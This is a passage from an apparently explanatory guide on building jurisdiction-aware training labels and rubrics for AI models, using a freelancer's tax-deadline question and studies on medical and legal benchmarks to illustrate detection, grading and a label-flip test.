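The developer's software puts the question to a model once for each of several named jurisdictions and compares the replies. If they differ, the question depends on jurisdiction. For the freelancer's question, they should look like this:

| Jurisdiction | Tax year that includes May 2026 | First return due |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | July 2025 to June 2026 | 31 October 2026 |
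| United States | Calendar year 2026 | 15 April 2027 |
| Canada | Calendar year 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 6 April 2026 to 5 April 2027 | 31 January 2028, if filed online |

These dates come from general knowledge, and anyone using them as reference answers should first confirm them with the tax authorities. They span 15 months, partly because May falls near the end of the Australian tax year and near the start of the British one. Relying on the American date would do our freelancer little harm, since her deadline is later, but a freelancer in Sydney who relied on it would file more than five months late.

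A model that doesn't know the local rules can miss the dependence altogether. It may give the American date for Australia, Canada and Britain too, and the question will then look universal. Suppose the software asks about *n* countries besides the United States, and the model knows each country's rule with probability *q* and otherwise repeats the American one. Then

*chance of missing the dependence* = (1 − *q*)^*n*

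With three other countries, the chance is about 13% if *q* is a half and 51% if *q* is a fifth. The real figures are probably higher, because a model that can't give one country's rule on an obscure topic is less likely to be able to give the others.

The choice of countries also matters. The United States and Canada both use 911, so comparing only those two would suggest that emergency numbers are the same everywhere. The developer can also check who sets the answer. If a legislature, regulator or tax office does, the developer should treat the question as jurisdiction-dependent even when all the replies agree.

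Where official texts are available, software can compare them instead of relying on a model's memory, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did with the two editions of their medical reference work. Models may also invent differences between jurisdictions, but the only consequence is an unnecessary check of the rules.

### Step 2: Fix the jurisdiction

Some questions contain clues about the country involved. A mention of HMRC, the British tax authority, almost certainly means the United Kingdom. A dollar sign could mean the United States, Canada, Australia or several other countries, and a spelling such as "organise" only makes an American writer less likely. The clue also has to show whose rules apply, since an American who writes "color" may be asking about her job in Leeds. When clues conflict, the safest entry is "unknown".

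The freelancer's question has no clues about jurisdiction. The developer can leave the jurisdiction unknown, or attach one drawn at random from the places where the intended users live. If the draw gives the United Kingdom, for example, the software adds "I live and work in the UK" to the question. A draw in proportion to use would almost never pick Tasmania, so small jurisdictions need a guaranteed minimum number of questions.

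The assistant also has to see the sentence that names the place. If only the labeller sees it, the reward model still learns from prompts that name no place, and the labels can then favour a short American answer even when they match the mix of users.

Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when different parties see the missing context, which was supplied through follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. People who checked a sample thought about 76% of the questions were important and about 90% of the answer sets were realistic. Judges then compared pairs of models. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won according to AI judges, excluding ties.

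| Who saw the context | GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39% to 53% | 47% to 47% |
| Judges only | 54% to 46% | 45% to 55% |
| Models and judges | 68% to 32% | 75% to 24% |

Context reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini. Llama led Claude when only the judges had the context, but Claude led easily when the models had it too. Judges who alone have the context partly reward lucky guesses, so the models need to see it too before judges can reward them for using it. Human judges also reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini, but only when the models saw the context, and they never put Llama ahead of Claude.

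Context also reduced the AI judges' ties in the first match from 8% to less than 1%, while human judges called slightly more ties when everyone had the context. The AI judges may have been picking winners based on very small differences.

Adding a location to a prompt can change answers that don't depend on location. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models place-neutral requests and told them that the user was in one of 193 countries. When asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, one model called time "a tide in Kiribati". On open-ended requests, the models mentioned the user's country in 3.8% to 31.7% of replies, depending on the model and on where the location appeared, compared with at most 0.04% when no location was given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 16.0% of replies when the location was in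 a user profile before the request, but in 3.8% when it was in the system prompt.

Even using the word "Unknown" in place of a country raised the rate for Llama 3.1 from 0.04% to between 0.5% and 2.9%. Some replies treated "Unknown" as a real place, with phrases such as "Unknown locals".

Col and Chan's system prompt also told the models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged them to add local details. None of this concerned tax or law, and a stray mention of Kiribati matters much less than a wrong deadline. Still, a developer can easily avoid the side effect by attaching a place only to questions that step 1 flagged, and by leaving the field out when the place is unknown.

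### Step 3: Find the rule that applied on the date

The labeller now needs the text of the rule. Attaching the right guideline restored much of the models' accuracy in the neuroradiology study, but a shorter text may work better. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that all seven Gemini models did better on American cases with an extract than with the full article, and the best reached 96.2%. The researchers think a full article distracts models with rules for other kinds of patient.

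Giving a model outdated guidance can be worse than giving it none. On 630 cases where the American guidance had recently changed, the updated article raised scores by an average of 15 percentage points. With the superseded article, every model scored lower than it did with no article.

Legal sources carry the same risk. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered them from memory, then with the relevant documents, and then with versions altered in details such as effective dates, exceptions and the territory a rule covered. The instructions allowed models to discount a text that seemed misleading.

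Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% from memory, 97.5% with the right documents and 14.0% with altered documents. With altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models were good at applying legal sources but poor at judging whether those sources were reliable.

This was a hard test, because the researchers designed the alterations to lead to wrong answers and a model could check them only against its memory. It also tested models on answering questions rather than grading answers. The paper presents the weakness as more acute in law than in medicine, but four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical text than with altered legal text.

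A developer therefore shouldn't leave it to the labeller to notice that a page is foreign or out of date. Software can check the place and the date first, provided that each extract carries them. The record for the freelancer's question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | United Kingdom |
| Applies to | Income from 6 April 2026 to 5 April 2027 |
| Rule | The online return is due by 31 January after the tax year ends |
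| Answer | 31 January 2028 |
| Source and date of check | None yet: confirm with HMRC |

The second row is easy to leave out, but a labeller given only "file online by 31 January" could accept 31 January 2027, which is a year too early.

### Step 4: Choose the labeller

Local experts know the rules best, but a worldwide product would need them in many places. HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025, shows how they can help and what can go wrong.

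For HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and an AI grader decides whether a response meets each one. Two of the seven themes relate to jurisdiction. According to *Medmarks* (2026), "global health" tests whether a response suits the local health system and diseases, and "context-seeking" tests whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for it.

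HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions, has 525 tasks from 50 countries and 26 specialties, according to *MDIA* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that at the test's launch in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a top score of 63.4%, for Astra itself, followed by 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI built the test and ran these comparisons. The overall scores don't show how often a model used the right country's rules.

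HealthBench's rubrics don't seem to be written for a single jurisdiction. Individual criteria can contain the rules of the place the conversation came from without identifying them as local. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, found this when they adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. One was a chest-pain case written in Brazilian Portuguese. After a plain translation into Japanese, its rubric still required Brazil's emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119, the Japanese number for an ambulance, and its response scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the adapted one. Of 54 responses from 18 models, none met the translated criterion on calling for help, and 48 met the Japanese one.

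The researchers also graded identical responses with both rubrics wherever the conversation hadn't changed. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% of unmodified criteria when the grader graded them a second time. For criteria that the AI draft had adapted to Japan, the figure was 25.5%. The ranking of the 18 models still stayed much the same, because many of the errors cancelled out in the averages. These errors may be acceptable when ranking models, but a developer who trains on the verdicts trains the model on each individual error.

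*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenyan researchers found Western clinical assumptions and too much reliance on expert opinion in HealthBench, and that they proposed criteria based on guidelines from Kenya, South Africa and the World Health Organization. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's rubrics have no formal link to medical evidence.

The later version's criteria are better supported by evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional against guidelines and found that 881 had support and 28 conflicted with the guideline. But a criterion that matches a guideline can still be wrong for a patient in another country.

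Hisada and colleagues offer a practical way to divide the work between experts and AI. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted the changes with citations. A specialist then accepted, rewrote or deleted each item, and two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing who had written what. The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of criteria from scratch, and both reviewers approved 93.6% without changes.

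The reviewers also caught five criteria that still contained foreign assumptions. All five looked local because the draft used a Japanese term, such as the name of an institution that doesn't offer the service in question. An ordinary reader would probably have missed them.

Once the rubrics were right, AI graders applied them well. All nine that the researchers tested agreed with the physicians' final verdicts more closely than individual physicians had agreed with one another. The rubrics supplied the local rules, so this doesn't show that the graders knew Japanese medicine. The result suggests that developers should have their experts write and check rules, and leave most of the grading to AI.

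An AI labeller with the right extract is probably enough for the freelancer's question, because the answer is a date. If she had also worked in Spain for half the year, someone would have to decide where she was resident, so the developer should send the question to a tax adviser. In the Polish procurement-law exam, an AI judge gave nearly full marks to bad legal reasoning even though it had the correct findings.

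If the developer has neither an expert nor a reliable source, it should leave the pair out of training. In the earlier example of 100,000 pairs, dropping the 2,000 in which a local rule competed with an American one would shrink the data by 2% and remove the labels that reversed the ranking. But the assistant would then learn nothing about those places, so the developer should keep a list of what it dropped and look for experts there.

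### Step 5: Grade the answers

When the prompt names the place, the rubric can include a specific criterion, such as "Says that the first return is due online by 31 January 2028." A second criterion should deduct points for a deadline from another country, even if the answer mentions HMRC.

When the jurisdiction is unknown, an assistant can respond well in at least three ways.

| Response | Example | Rubric line |
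|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Which country do you pay tax in?" | "Asks whose tax rules apply, and gives no deadline as if it were universal." |
| State the scope | "In the US, it's due on 15 April 2027. Other countries have different dates." | "Names the jurisdiction next to the deadline, gets that deadline right and says that others differ." |
| Cover several | Dates for the US, the UK and Australia | "Gives the right deadline for every country it names, and tells other users to check theirs." |

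The developer should treat these three lines as alternatives. If the rubric added up their points, a long response that did all three would score highest.

Which response is best depends on how much of people's time each one takes. Let *k* be the time it takes to answer a clarifying question, *s* the time to read a scoped answer and *m* the time to read an answer covering several countries. Let *e* be the share of users outside the one country in the scoped answer, and *u* the share outside all the countries in the longer one. If users whose country is missing have to write back, then

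*cost of asking* = *k*

*cost of stating the scope* = *s* + *e* × *k*

*cost of covering several* = *m* + *u* × *k*

In the earlier example's invented mix of users, 60% live outside the United States and 25% live outside all three countries in the longer answer. If *k* is 15 seconds, *s* is 3 and *m* is 10, asking takes an average of 15 seconds, stating the scope takes 12 and covering three countries takes about 14. The differences are small, so a labeller has no reason to insist on a question every time.

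Mistakes can matter more than reading time. If 5% of the users outside the United States overlook the words "In the US", asking is better than a scoped answer once the mistake is as bad for each of them as losing about two minutes. Missing a tax deadline is usually worse than that. For the freelancer's question, an assistant should therefore ask, or list several countries clearly enough that nobody mistakes one date for a general rule.

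In an emergency, a response that only asks a question wastes time. The rubric should require the response to begin with "Call your local emergency number now", and accept a list of numbers labelled by country.

A rubric that always rewards asking for a location would teach the assistant to ask even when it doesn't need to. A line with negative points can prevent this: "Asks for a location that the conversation already gives, or that would not change the answer". The assistant should also ask for the specific fact it needs. For a tax question, "Which country do you pay tax in?" is better than "Where are you?", because someone on holiday would answer the second with the wrong country.

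*InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length because length can influence automated grading. A similar adjustment to training labels could favour short answers that cover only the United States, unless the rubric gives enough points for covering other jurisdictions.

Clarifying questions are hard to grade fairly because their benefit comes in the next reply. If step 2 has drawn a jurisdiction, the developer can withhold it until the assistant asks, have software reply with it (for example, "the UK") and then grade the final answer. The labeller would then compare two complete exchanges, one of which took a little longer.

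Developers' published statements offer some support for asking selectively. OpenAI says that Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks "focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". By that standard, Astra should ask the freelancer where she pays tax. But OpenAI is describing a product, not instructing labellers, and it doesn't say whether an unstated country counts as a routine gap.

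HealthBench's context-seeking theme comes closer to a published grading standard. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, a free ChatGPT model, asks for missing context more reliably than older models did, but according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, nobody outside the company has verified its results. In the Japanese test, models scored lowest on average in context awareness, which includes asking for clarification.

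### Step 6: Test whether the label flips

The last step checks the labeller itself. The developer writes two versions of a prompt that differ only in the jurisdiction, and two answers, each right in one place and wrong in the other. For the freelancer's question, the answers could be "15 April 2027" and "31 January 2028". The first should win when the prompt says she pays tax in the United States, and the second when it says the United Kingdom. The measure is

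*flip rate* = question pairs with both labels right / all question pairs

A tie counts as a wrong label because each version has one right answer. The flip rate shows when a labeller defaults to one jurisdiction, which ordinary accuracy can miss. The table applies only if one of the two jurisdictions is always the United States.

| Labeller | Labels that are right | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies American rules | 50% | 0% |
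| Chooses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Always applies the named jurisdiction's rules | 100% | 100% |

The flip rate can't be higher than the labeller's accuracy in its weaker jurisdiction. In the neuroradiology study, for example, OpenAI's o3 averaged 57% when the prompt named a guideline, but it scored 37% for the non-American guidelines, so it can have switched correctly in at most 37% of the cases. That study tested answers rather than labels. When a labeller fails to switch, the developer should also record which answer it chose both times. A labeller that mostly sticks to the American answer has a default, while one that sticks to either answer equally often may be guessing.

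A labeller could pass the test without knowing any tax law, just by matching "HMRC" in an answer to "UK" in the prompt. The basic answers should therefore contain no place names, and the test should include decoys such as "In the UK, it's due on 15 April 2027". The five criteria that looked Japanese but weren't show why these precautions matter.

The test also needs questions whose labels must *not* change with the user's location. If a labeller changes its verdict on whether Panadol and Tylenol are the same drug when the user moves from Boston to Sydney, it is reacting to the place name itself. A third version of each jurisdiction-dependent prompt can leave out the place, to check that the labeller then prefers a clarifying question to a confident guess. The developer should also swap the order of the answers, as in ordinary comparisons. Dates can change the correct label too, as with the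 two British workers who lost their jobs either side of 1 January 2027.

Bergamaschi and colleagues built paired patient cases, which are the closest thing to a ready-made test set. They gave their grader the criteria for the right region, so their results don't show whether a labeller would switch criteria by itself. Someone could build a flip test from the same cases with one plan that meets only the American criteria and another that meets only the International ones.

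A flip test doesn't need to be large. If the true flip rate is 80%, a test with 100 pairs would usually measure it to within about eight percentage points. But those 100 pairs should all come from the same place, because a worldwide average would hide it if a labeller switched perfectly between California and England but failed every pair from Tasmania.
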